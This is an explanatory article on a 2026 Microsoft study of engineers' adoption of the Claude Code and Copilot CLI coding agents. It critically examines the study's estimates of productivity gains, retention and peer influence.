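# Microsoft's 2026 study of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI among its own engineers

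## What did Microsoft roll out, and what did the study ask?

In July 2026, Microsoft researchers Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva published a study of two AI coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. They examined how tens of thousands of the company's engineers took up the tools between January and April. Their main estimate is that engineers who started early merged about 24% more pull requests (packages of finished code changes) than they would have without the tools. They also found that first use spread mostly through colleagues, and that the gain had not faded by the end of April.

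At this scale, the underlying AI models can cost millions of dollars a year. A company that misjudges who will use the tools, or what they will produce, can spend that money without shipping software any faster.

### Agents, terminals and pull requests

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a program that connects a model to tools so it can read files, edit code and run commands towards a goal the user sets. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats.

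For example, if a user asks the agent to "fix the failing tests", it runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the main code behaves as it should, and reads the error messages. It then finds, reads and edits the relevant files, and reruns the tests to see whether the fix worked. If something still fails, the agent uses the new error message in its next attempt. A long task can involve dozens of such steps, and the user can interrupt at any point with a correction.

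Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its tools, manages what text the model receives, and sets what the agent may do without asking first. The distinction matters for this study because an engineer using Copilot CLI and one using Claude Code could have had the same model in different harnesses. When GitHub (2026) announced the general release of Copilot CLI, the tool offered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside models from OpenAI and Google.

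Both products are command-line tools (CLI stands for command-line interface), so people use them by typing in a terminal, a window that takes text commands instead of offering buttons and menus. Terminal users normally have to know the exact command. With Copilot CLI, according to GitHub's introductory guide, they type a request in ordinary language and the agent works out which commands would carry it out. By default, the agent asks for confirmation before it changes or runs a file, but users can waive this. In GitHub's example, a user who approves the deletion command `rm` for a whole session lets the agent delete any file in or below the current folder without asking again. By February 2026, Copilot CLI also had an "autopilot" mode, in which the agent works through a task without stopping for approval, and a "plan" mode, in which it first asks questions and drafts a plan for the user to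 approve.

Working with an agent is different from using code completion. Most engineers write code in an IDE (integrated development environment), an editor with built-in tools for building and debugging software. There, a completion tool suggests the next piece of code as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts it or keeps typing. GitHub classes completion and chat as "assistive" features, which people use as they do their own work. An agent can work alone for a good while. The Microsoft researchers quote a senior developer who said that each round with the agent took 10 to 15 minutes, and that the delay was useful because it left time to review other people's code or sit in a meeting.

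The editor and terminal tools overlap, because Copilot inside the editor also has an agent mode that can choose which files to change, propose terminal commands for the user's approval and keep correcting its work until the task is complete. The study's term "IDE Copilot" therefore covers completion, chat and this agent mode.

The study measures output in merged pull requests. To change shared code, an engineer first makes the changes on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code alone, and then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the changes to the main code. Automated checks run. In code review, colleagues read the changes, often line by line, and comment on them. The author revises, and once the reviewers are satisfied and the checks pass, someone merges the changes into the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs before they reach the main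 code as one purpose of this process.

The researchers counted a pull request as merged if it was completed within 28 days of its creation. The fixed window gives a pull request created in late April as much time to get through review as one created in early January. They counted only pull requests on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other service for hosting code, so they undercounted the pull requests of engineers who do part of their work elsewhere. A one-line correction counts the same as a month's worth of new features, and the researchers acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

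A token is the unit of text that a language model processes and that its provider charges for. Anthropic says a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. Agents use many tokens because the model has to process every file they open and every error message they read.

The square brackets after an estimate give its 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data under the statistical model used. For the headline result, +24.0% [+14.5%, +33.7%], the central estimate is 24%, but values from about 15% to about 34% also fit the data reasonably well. The interval accounts for noise in the data but not for errors in the model, which could arise, for instance, if the early adopters were going to have a busy spring with or without the tools.

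### From December 2025 to June 2026

Microsoft was both a competitor and a large customer of Anthropic. It owns GitHub and sells GitHub Copilot, a coding product. But its developer division had started using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2025, according to a January 2026 article from The Verge that is available in full as Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*. GitHub put Copilot CLI into public preview in September 2025. In December, Microsoft began giving selected divisions and employees access to Claude Code. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, which relays later reporting by The Verge's Tom Warren, says project managers and designers got access as well as developers.

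The researchers take 5 January 2026 as the start of the rollout. Later that month, The Verge reported that CoreAI, an engineering group that works on AI, had been testing Claude Code for some months. It also reported that Microsoft had asked its Experiences + Devices division, which makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface, to install Claude Code the week before the article. The company expected its software engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and to report on how they compared. Storyboard18's *Microsoft asks non-developer employees to code using AI* (2026) reported the same news on 23 January.

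Those dates put the request to Experiences + Devices at around mid-January. The researchers drew their early adopters from people who were active on either tool between 5 and 11 January, so the request probably does not explain why they started, though it may well explain why some later users did. In LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson played the matter down, saying that companies regularly try out competing products to understand the market.

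Copilot CLI left public preview on 25 February, about halfway through the study. GitHub said then that it had shipped hundreds of improvements since September. Engineers who tried the tool in the first week of January used rather different software from those who tried it in April, and any average over the four months combines those versions. The data end on 29 April, 115 days after the start.

In May The Verge reported that Microsoft would cancel most of its internal Claude Code licences. The Experiences + Devices division was to stop using the tool by 30 June and move to Copilot CLI. Rajesh Jha, the executive vice president in charge of the division, gave the reasons in an internal memo. He wrote that Microsoft had offered both tools to learn quickly and benchmark them in real work, and that Copilot CLI had turned out to be "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub" to suit Microsoft's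 own code, workflows and security requirements. Mint also quotes him as saying that GitHub had already made significant improvements in response to feedback from inside Microsoft.

The Verge's sources also gave cost as a motive. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, and as The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* relays, dropping the licences on that date would lower operating costs as the new financial year began. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* notes that the company had not publicly explained the decision. Many outlets ran the story, but they were all repeating The Verge, so they add little evidence. The cost motive rests on unnamed sources and the timing, but it is plausible and compatible with Jha's account, since Microsoft could want both a tool it controls and lower costs.

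The same reports say that Microsoft's developers had tended to prefer Claude Code, and that Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features. They also say that Claude models would remain available in Copilot CLI, so Microsoft was withdrawing only the Claude Code tool from Experiences + Devices.

### What the engineers already had

These engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their IDEs when Microsoft rolled out the two command-line tools. In 2025, Microsoft told The Verge that 91% of its engineering teams used GitHub Copilot. The people in the study who never opened Claude Code or Copilot CLI therefore had an AI assistant in their editor the whole time, as did the adopters, both before they adopted the new tools and in the weeks when they didn't use them.

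The study therefore measures what command-line agents add to the AI tools engineers already had, not the difference between working with AI and working without it. Any gain from IDE Copilot would already be in the baseline, and the 24% would come on top of it. If an engineer moved a task from the editor's agent mode to the terminal and finished it no sooner, the study would record more use of a command-line agent and no extra output, even if AI helped greatly with the task in both places. A result of zero would have meant that the new tools added nothing to the old ones, not that AI does nothing for programmers.

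### Five questions in two studies

The researchers set themselves five questions:

1. Which engineers try Copilot CLI?
2. Which of them keep using it?
3. Does using command-line agents lead to more merged pull requests?
4. Does it matter whether the agent is Claude Code or Copilot CLI?
5. Among the engineers who use these tools, who benefits most?

They answered the first two questions in what they call the adoption study, which covers only Copilot CLI because Claude Code was rolled out unevenly. An engineer who never opened Claude Code may have had no interest in it or no licence, and a statistical model of who chooses a tool would give misleading results if it treated both cases as a choice. For a similar reason, the researchers dropped from this sample two divisions where Claude Code licences were widespread, as well as people whose licence Microsoft had withdrawn. When they re-ran the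 analysis on two other versions of the sample, the direction and ranking of the results stayed the same.

The outcomes study covers both tools and addresses the other three questions. It starts with people who had already adopted at least one of the tools, so it does not need to model who had access. For the third question, the researchers first compared what early adopters merged as a group with an estimate of what they would have merged without the tools, based on the records of engineers who used neither. They then compared each engineer's weeks of tool use with the same engineer's weeks without it. They used only this second method for the remaining two questions.

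The outcomes study selects people by their tool use and pull requests, not their job titles, so its "engineers" may include people in other roles who do engineering-like work. It requires at least two merged pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout, which excludes the designers and project managers who picked up Claude Code in January without having merged any code before. The 24% therefore doesn't include any gains they made.

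In addition to the activity records, the researchers used a survey with 609 responses from people who had attended an internal event about these tools. They use it mainly for quotations that might explain their numerical results. One respondent said Copilot CLI wrote nearly all the code for changes they made after the workshop, including splitting up a huge test project, which they would never have taken on before. Such comments help suggest how a gain might come about, but they are a poor guide to how common the experience was, because people who attend an event about coding agents and then answer a survey on it are likely to be keener on the tools than their colleagues.

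The three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages its staff to use them and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They say they were under no explicit pressure, but that their closeness to the subject may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. This possible bias matters most for the fourth question, which compares Copilot CLI with a rival's product, Claude Code. The deadline for Experiences + Devices to stop using Claude Code had already passed when the study came out.

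The researchers also disclose that GitHub Copilot, running mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus models, wrote the code that analysed the data and drew the figures for every quantitative result. It also wrote the first draft of the paper from the analysis files, and later helped to reorganise and edit the text. The researchers say that the questions, study designs, choices of method and interpretations are their own, and they take responsibility for the accuracy of the whole. A mistake in the analysis code could affect any of the results, and anyone who wanted to re-run the analysis would need Microsoft's internal records on its staff and their code.

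## Who tried Copilot CLI, and who kept using it?

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva found in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) that engineers who already used GitHub Copilot in their editor were more likely than others to try Copilot CLI, but slightly less likely to keep using it. Engineers who had been creating a lot of pull requests were more likely both to try it and to keep using it. Seniority and years at Microsoft made less difference. Whether an engineer's colleagues were already using the tool predicted first use better than any of these factors.

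### Which engineers the results describe

The researchers started with every Microsoft employee who had a software engineer job title, and removed four groups:

- everyone in two large divisions that had broad access to Claude Code
- people elsewhere in the company who had a Claude Code licence
- people who had once held a Claude Code licence and no longer did
- people who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026

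The researchers excluded engineers who had Claude Code so that everyone left in the sample faced the same choice of whether to use a command-line agent at all. An engineer with Claude Code might open Copilot CLI to compare the two, or ignore it because Claude Code was good enough. The researchers also excluded people who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January, because their first use had already happened.

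The results therefore don't describe engineers who had a choice of agents. The researchers don't name the two divisions, but CoreAI and Experiences + Devices are the obvious candidates, since The Verge reported in January that both were testing Claude Code. If that guess is right, the sample leaves out the people who build many of Microsoft's best-known products, as Experiences + Devices is a division whose products include Bing and Edge, according to LeadDev. It also leaves out the engineers Microsoft told in May to replace Claude Code with Copilot CLI, so these results are a poor guide to how that switch went.

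The sample probably also misses the most eager early users. GitHub had offered Copilot CLI as a public preview since September 2025, and engineers who looked for a terminal agent that autumn may well have used it before January. The engineers left in the sample either hadn't heard of the tool or hadn't got around to trying it.

### How the two models work

To study first use, the researchers gave each engineer one row of data per week, starting on 5 January. An engineer who first opened Copilot CLI in the sixth week has five rows marked 0, one row marked 1, and no rows after that. An engineer who never opened it has a 0 for every week until the end of April. They then fitted this model, a logistic regression:

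$$\log\frac{p_{i,w}}{1-p_{i,w}} = \alpha_w + \gamma_{o(i)} + \beta^\top X_i + \delta^\top S_{i,w}$$

Here $p_{i,w}$ is the chance that engineer $i$, who hasn't used Copilot CLI before, opens it in week $w$. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which the next part explains. On the right:

- $\alpha_w$ is the same for everyone in a given week, so it absorbs anything that affects the whole company at once, such as a holiday.
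- $\gamma_{o(i)}$ does the same for the engineer's division, whose leaders may have pushed the tool harder than others did.
- $X_i$ holds the engineer's career stage, tenure, earlier pull-request activity and earlier use of IDE Copilot.
- $S_{i,w}$ describes how many of the engineer's colleagues had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days, and whether their manager had.

The researchers wanted to estimate the weights $\beta$ and $\delta$. If the head of a division full of senior engineers told everyone to install Copilot CLI, seniority would look like a reason to try the tool unless the model included a division term. With that term, the estimate for seniority comes from differences between engineers in the same division. The researchers also accounted for the dependence between each engineer's weekly rows when calculating the margins of error.

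The retention model has only one row for each person who tried Copilot CLI. The row is marked 1 if the person used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use, and 0 otherwise. The predictors are the same, with colleagues' use measured in the week the person started. The researchers left out anyone who started in the last two weeks of the data, since the data didn't cover their full 14 days.

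Both models describe associations, so they don't show that getting more people to use IDE Copilot would cause more of them to open Copilot CLI. They also can't account for things that happen to one engineer in one week, like a vacation or a new personal project.

### What a change in odds means

The researchers report each result as a percentage change in odds, which is easy to misread as a change in probability. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines odds as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the reference group keeps using Copilot CLI, its odds of staying are 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1. A group with 31% higher odds has odds of 1.31, so the share that stays is 1.31 divided by 2.31, or about 57%. It would be wrong to add 31 to 50 and get 81%, or to raise 50% by 31% of itself and get 66%.

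*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) gives a medical example. If 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% survive on a placebo, the odds of survival are 2.4 times as high with the drug, but the chance of survival is only 1.2 times as high. The two measures are close when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, and differ more as it becomes more common.

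Whatever share of the reference group keeps using Copilot CLI, 31% higher odds of staying would raise that share by at most about 7 percentage points, and 15% lower odds would reduce it by at most about 4. These are the study's largest retention figures for earlier coding activity and earlier use of IDE Copilot, so neither factor can separate people who stay from people who leave very sharply.

Few engineers probably try the tool for the first time in any one week, so a percentage increase in the weekly odds is close to the same increase in probability. Over four months, the relative difference in how many have tried it shrinks. If 3% of the reference engineers who hadn't yet tried the tool did so each week, the weekly figure for engineers with 83% higher odds would be about 5.4%. After 16 weeks, 39% of the reference engineers would have tried it, compared with 59% of the others, or about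 50% more.

### Who tried it and who stayed

| Predictor | Reference group | Odds of trying | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of IDE Copilot use in the 13 weeks before the rollout | None | +49% (1–14 days) to +83% (60 or more) | 12% to 15% lower at all three levels of use |
| Pull requests created per week before the rollout | None | +19% (up to 1) to +34% (2 or more) | +13% (up to 1), +14% (1–2), +31% (2 or more) |
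| Career stage | Mid-level engineer (IC4) | IC2 −13%, IC3 −14%, IC5 about +22%, managers no clear difference | Little clear difference |
| Years at Microsoft | 5–15 years | +11% in the first year, otherwise no clear difference | No clear difference |

The researchers counted a day of IDE Copilot use if the engineer accepted at least one code suggestion or sent at least one chat message. That is a low threshold, but the period had fewer than 70 weekdays, including holidays, so an engineer with 60 or more days of use was using Copilot almost every working day.

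Busy coders had more occasions to try an agent, so it makes sense that more of them did. Their higher retention is harder to interpret, because someone who codes every day has about ten days in two weeks to use Copilot CLI, while someone who codes one day a week has two and can hardly reach five days of use. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect how often people code rather than how much they liked the tool. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that only the busiest engineers were more likely to stay, but their figures show higher odds at every level of activity, with a jump at the highest level.

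The reference group here also mixes engineers who created no pull requests with those who created them only on GitHub, because the count covers only Azure DevOps. If the GitHub engineers were as likely to use Copilot CLI as other active coders, the true differences are larger than the table shows.

IC stands for individual contributor, and higher numbers mean more senior roles. One survey respondent offered a reason why senior engineers might be more willing to try an agent. The respondent wrote that the tools suit experienced developers, who can break work into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. That fits the pattern among individual contributors, but the estimates for continued use were close to zero for senior engineers and noisy for junior ones, and only IC2's was statistically significant.

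An earlier trial at Microsoft found the opposite pattern. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 1,746 developers. In September 2022, Microsoft randomly chose about half of them to get GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. By the end of the data in 2024, 79.2% of junior developers had adopted it, compared with 74.4% of senior ones. The gap by tenure was wider, with 81.6% adoption among developers with shorter service and 72.1% among those with longer service.

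The tools are different enough to explain some of this, since supervising an agent for ten minutes takes more skill in delegation than accepting a suggested line of code. But the two sets of figures also measure different things. Cui and colleagues give plain adoption rates, while the 2026 figures compare engineers who are alike on everything else in the model, including tenure. A new graduate is usually both junior and new to the company, and the 2026 model multiplies those two effects on the odds scale. An IC2 engineer in their first year therefore has odds of 0.87 times 1.11, or about 0.97, relative to an IC4 engineer with 5 to 15 years at the company. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the figures don't show that Microsoft's youngest engineers stayed away from Copilot CLI.

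The first-year figure of +11% may be due to chance. With colleagues' use included, the two models contain 48 comparisons with a reference group. Even if there were no real differences, about two or three of these would be statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers corrected for this in a later analysis of who gains most from the tools, on the grounds that it covered eight career levels and five tenure bands. The adoption study has the same levels and bands, but they made no such correction there. Chance could explain a single +11%, but it is unlikely to explain the large, steadily rising figures for IDE Copilot use.

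### Did IDE Copilot users go back to a familiar tool?

The researchers suggest that engineers who trust the AI in their editor will try Copilot CLI but may never form the habit, because they can return to the tool they know. An engineer who likes Copilot CLI and has no familiar alternative has more reason to keep using it.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. If habit led people back to the editor, the effect should have been strongest among those who used IDE Copilot every working day and close to zero among those who had used it a few times since October. But the odds of continuing to use Copilot CLI were lower by about the same amount at every level of IDE Copilot use, compared with people who never used it. Noise could be hiding a real trend across those levels.

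Those who never did were unusual at Microsoft, where 91% of engineering teams used GitHub Copilot. Some of them may do most of their work in a terminal. For them, Copilot CLI would have been the first version of Copilot that suited how they worked, and they might have kept using it for that reason, whatever other tools they had.

This could also be a selection effect, caused by who tried the tool rather than what happened afterward. The retention model includes only people who tried Copilot CLI, and some needed a stronger reason to try it than others. An engineer who hadn't used IDE Copilot for three months probably had a strong reason to open Copilot CLI, while a daily Copilot user might have opened it out of mild curiosity. The engineers who tried it with no IDE Copilot history could therefore be a more motivated group, and more likely to keep using it for that reason alone.

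Epidemiologists call this index event bias, and it can reverse the sign of a result. In *Adjustment for index event bias in genome-wide association studies of subsequent events*, Dudbridge, Allen and colleagues (2019) studied a variant of the MUC5B gene that strongly raises the risk of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Among patients, the variant seemed to go with longer survival. When they adjusted for the fact that the data included only people who already had the disease, it went with shorter survival.

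Here is how this could work at Microsoft, using invented numbers. Suppose half of all engineers are keen on command-line agents. Among engineers who never used IDE Copilot, 60% of the keen ones and 10% of the rest try Copilot CLI. Among IDE Copilot users, 75% of the keen ones and 20% of the rest try it. Of those who try it, 70% of the keen engineers and 20% of the others keep using it, regardless of what they used before, so IDE Copilot has no effect on staying. Even so, 59.5% of the IDE Copilot users who try the CLI stay, compared with 62.9% of the non-users who try it. The IDE Copilot users' odds of staying are 13% lower, which is within the range the researchers found.

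So the lower retention of IDE Copilot users is weak evidence that they had a fallback. A better test would track the same engineers' use of IDE Copilot over time. If the researchers are right, those who dropped Copilot CLI should have used IDE Copilot less while trying it and then returned to their old level.

The difference is small, and other factors can outweigh it. Multiplying the study's estimates together gives an engineer who used IDE Copilot almost every day and created at least two pull requests a week 11% to 15% higher odds of staying than someone who had done neither. Going back to the editor also doesn't mean giving up on agents, since IDE Copilot has an agent mode, and the two products have become more similar. Endicott reports in *Microsoft upgrades Copilot for Visual Studio to reduce AI coding mistakes* that Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor now runs on the same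 technology as Copilot CLI. In Microsoft's own test, the new version completed 124 of 157 coding tasks, while the old one completed 103 with the same AI models.

### Is five days in two weeks the same as staying?

The researchers chose five days of use because that is roughly half the working days in a typical two-week period. They call the result "sustained early use", which is a fair name, but it measures lasting use less well. An engineer who opens Copilot CLI every day for one week and never again counts as retained, while one who uses it every Tuesday and Thursday for the rest of the year does not, because only four of those days fall within the first 14.

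The researchers also ran the model with a looser threshold of 3 days and a stricter one of 7, and report that it "fits" at all three. This offers little reassurance, because a model can fit at each threshold while its estimates change, and they don't give the odds for 3 or 7 days. More importantly, all three versions stop after two weeks. The researchers had more than three months of further data on people who started in early January, so they could have counted how many were still using the tool in April.

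Other measures handle regular light use better. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption* (2026) describes a measure that requires use on at least two days in a rolling 28-day window. An engineer who used the tool every Tuesday and Thursday would qualify for as long as the habit lasted, while one who used it for only a week would drop out within about a month. In the earlier Copilot trial, Cui and colleagues followed people for months after they adopted the tool, so they could detect differences that appear too late for a two-week measure. Developers who had been at their company for less time were more likely to still be using Copilot after the first month, while junior and senior developers kept using it at similar rates.

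### The missing adoption rate

The text of the Microsoft paper reports that frequent IDE Copilot users had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, but it doesn't give the share of engineers in the sample who tried it, or the share of those who counted as retained. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises caution with studies that publish only relative measures, because a large relative difference can go with a small absolute one.

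The omission is odd because a complete list of eligible engineers is one of the study's main advantages. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) had to detect coding agents on GitHub from traces such as configuration files and branch names, so they couldn't tell people who don't use an agent from people whose agent leaves no trace. Microsoft's researchers could see which eligible engineers used Copilot CLI and which didn't.

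Other companies have released such figures. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, reported that Claude Code use at Uber rose from 32% in December 2025 to 63% by February 2026, while use of editor-based tools levelled off. Microsoft itself let Cui and colleagues publish adoption rates from the earlier trial. Only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. After Microsoft sent two reminder emails in February 2023, the figure reached 42.5% within two weeks.

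A company planning its own rollout needs such numbers to estimate how many people will use a tool and how much their use will cost. An 83% increase in the odds could mean that 1.8 engineers in every 100 try the tool in a given week instead of 1, or that 17 do instead of 10.

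## Did engineers pick up the tool from colleagues?

Microsoft engineers were far more likely to try Copilot CLI if the people around them had recently used it. Some probably picked it up from colleagues. But the same pattern would appear if similar people tend to work together, or if a whole team got the same training or was encouraged by its manager to try the tool. The researchers couldn't tell how much each of these contributed.

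### Three kinds of colleague

For each engineer and each week, Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked who had used Copilot CLI in the previous 14 days. They looked at three kinds of colleague:

- reviewer peers, the people with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three code reviews in the 13 weeks before the rollout
- skip-level peers, the engineers who report up to the same manager's manager
- the engineer's direct manager

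For each of the two peer groups, the researchers calculated the share of colleagues who had used the tool and sorted the shares into bands. The table compares engineers in the top band with engineers who had no colleagues in that group using the tool.

| Who had used Copilot CLI | Odds of trying it | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager | +82% | +22% |
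| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | +54% | A similar rise |

An increase of 216% means the odds are 3.16 times as high. If 5% of engineers with no skip-level peers on the tool try it in a given week, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.16 gives 0.166, which is a chance of about 14%. On the same assumption, a manager's use raises the chance from 5% to about 9%, and reviewers' use raises it to 7.5%.

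Colleagues' use also predicted whether engineers kept using the tool better than anything else the researchers describe. The +66% for skip-level peers is about twice the +31% for the busiest coders, and could raise the share of people who stay by up to 13 percentage points. By the researchers' figures, both first use and retention were social, although their summary calls first use "substantially social" and retention "substantially behavioral".

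### Influence, similarity and shared causes

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) asks the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. In its example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends because they both like thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

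All three could happen with Copilot CLI. An engineer might see a colleague finish a tedious job with it and ask how (influence). People who like terminal tools might join the same teams and each try it on their own (homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected). Or a director might tell a group to try it, a team might go to a training day together, or the tool might work well on a team's shared code.

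Homophily is hard to rule out because it produces the same pattern of adoption as influence. If your colleague started using the tool last week, they are probably keen on such tools. If keen people tend to work together, you are probably keen too, and so more likely to start next week, even if the two of you never talk. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't separate homophily from influence unless researchers measure the underlying trait well enough or make strong assumptions about how it works.

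In the Microsoft study, the colleagues' use came first, so an engineer who had never opened Copilot CLI can't have won them over by using it. But a shared cause could still explain the pattern, because it rarely affects everyone on the same day. Suppose 40 skip-level peers attend a training session in March. Twelve try the tool that week, and others start over the next two weeks. After the first week, those who haven't started have more than a quarter of their peers on the tool and a higher chance of starting, and the training could explain both.

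The model's week and division terms don't catch this, because a training session for 40 people in one week is too local for either.

The researchers could add a term for each skip-level group in each week, but they could then no longer estimate their strongest result. In any given week, everyone in a group who hasn't tried the tool has the same set of skip-level peers who have, so there is no difference in exposure to compare within the group. Reviewer peers do differ between members of the same group, so the researchers could still test the +54% this way. The checks they report instead changed who was in the sample, and the +54% moved by only a few points. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the sample, but it does little to rule out an effect of training days.

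### The wider group predicted more than the closer one

The wider skip-level group was a better predictor of adoption than an engineer's code reviewers were. One might expect the reviewers to matter most if engineers had mostly learned by watching each other. Shared causes would produce this pattern, since people under the same senior manager often share priorities, training and code, while reviewers may come from elsewhere in the company.

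The difference between reviewers and skip-level peers could have more innocent explanations. A reviewer may see only the finished code and never learn which tool produced it, while skip-level peers might talk about their tools in meetings and group chats. And because the two groups overlap and the model includes both measures, the reviewer figure covers only what skip-level peers' use doesn't already predict.

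The reviewer measure may also be noisier. If an engineer has five reviewer peers, the share goes from zero to 20% when one of them tries the tool. In a group of 40, the share is a better measure of how common the tool is in that part of the company. Such noise usually makes a real association look weaker, so the ranking of the two groups is some evidence for shared causes, but far from conclusive.

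### How wrong such estimates can be

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) followed the spread of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. The service looked highly contagious because, in an early comparison, users with at least one friend on it were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without one.

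They then matched each of these users with someone who had no friend on the service but was just as likely to have one, judging by 46 personal and network characteristics. The ratio fell from nine to about three. Over the whole period, similarity explained just over half of the adoption that had looked like influence. The remainder was an upper limit on influence, because friends might have seen the same advertising. Simpler methods had overstated influence by 300% to 700%. The error was largest in the early weeks, because the first adopters were unusually similar to one another.

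Those percentages don't apply to Microsoft, where the researchers had already adjusted for seniority, tenure, coding activity and use of Copilot in the editor. But they too were studying the early months of a new tool. The two studies differ on the role of direct contact. Aral and colleagues found that, after matching, users who exchanged more messages with their adopter friends were about twice as likely to adopt, whereas at Microsoft the group defined by direct contact was the weaker predictor.

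Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, checked their estimates against an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some posts where a user's friend shared a link. The experiment measured how much seeing such posts made people share the link themselves. A simple comparison without the experiment overstated this effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographics barely reduced the error, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it.

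By that standard, seniority and tenure are probably weak controls, and past use of IDE Copilot is a better one. A record of how quickly each engineer took up earlier terminal tools might be even better. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their encouraging result may not extend to new behaviours, and using a coding agent in a terminal was new to many engineers. Colleagues' influence is therefore probably smaller than the +216% suggests, though nobody can tell from these data by how much.

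### What programmers say about learning from each other

Well before the Microsoft rollout, Murphy-Hill and Murphy interviewed 18 programmers for *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools* (2010). The programmers rated watching a colleague and getting a colleague's recommendation as the most effective ways to discover a tool. They gave trust as a reason, and said it helped to see a tool solve a real problem. But when they described how they had found particular tools, they more often mentioned stumbling on them or following a tutorial.

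A follow-up study by Murphy-Hill, Lee and colleagues, *How Do Users Discover New Tools in Software Development and Beyond?*, found less support for the idea. The researchers recruited 76 software users, including students on work placements, to report the tools they discovered at work. Of 45 chance discoveries, 31 came from exploring the software and 10 from a colleague. The average user would get a useful recommendation about once every two months and learn by watching someone about once every eight months. The programmers in the study didn't rate colleagues as especially effective, and tended to put exploring the software first.

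The Microsoft paper cites both of these projects for the claim that learning tools from peers is "highly effective". The interviews support that claim, but the diary study doesn't. The diary study may be a poor guide to coding agents, though, because most of its discoveries were small features that a user could come across in a menu, and an engineer is unlikely to find a new terminal agent that way.

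Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues provide stronger support in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools*. They surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists, and found that being able to see peers use security tools predicted a developer's own use better than thinking security was important did. However, the data are self-reported, and a workplace where everyone can see the tools in use may well require them.

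Murphy-Hill also worked on a study of the one-page newsletters that Google posts in its restrooms, some of which are about developer tools. *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?* (Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compared the use of 12 command-line tools after such a newsletter with an estimate of their use without it, and found that the newsletters generally raised use. If a newsletter about Copilot CLI had gone up in one Microsoft building, engineers there might have started using the tool within a few weeks of one another because they had all read it, without discussing it. In the Microsoft model, that would look like the tool spreading between colleagues.

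### A randomised rollout of another Copilot

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in email, documents and meetings. In 66 large firms, they randomly gave licences to half of 7,137 workers. Licensed workers used the tool in 41% of weeks on average, and having licensed coworkers made almost no difference. Going from no licensed coworkers to the typical share, about 12%, was associated with an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks in which workers used the tool.

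Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and the employer explained more of the variation in use than people's earlier work habits did. Dillon and colleagues suspect the cause was differences in training or management, which they couldn't observe.

This is an imperfect test of peer influence. Participants got licences at random, but the number of a worker's colleagues who had joined the study or received one of the firm's other licences wasn't random. The researchers say they can't treat the coworker figure as causal. They also counted colleagues who had a licence even if those colleagues never used it, and few workers had many such colleagues. Still, the result gives some reason to suspect that part of what looks like peer influence at Microsoft comes from an organisation's own efforts.

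### "Peer pressure, not mandates"

Murphy-Hill and colleagues advise companies to make engineers' use of these tools "visible and socially reinforced". But they measured use from activity logs and had no record of whether anyone saw it. An engineer whose ten closest colleagues used Copilot CLI in private would count as highly exposed.

The advice is easy to follow, and a short demonstration at a team meeting is unlikely to do harm. But if engineers have little influence on each other, it makes more sense to approach people who are likely to adopt the tool, as Aral and colleagues argue about products in general. At Microsoft, these would include heavy users of IDE Copilot.

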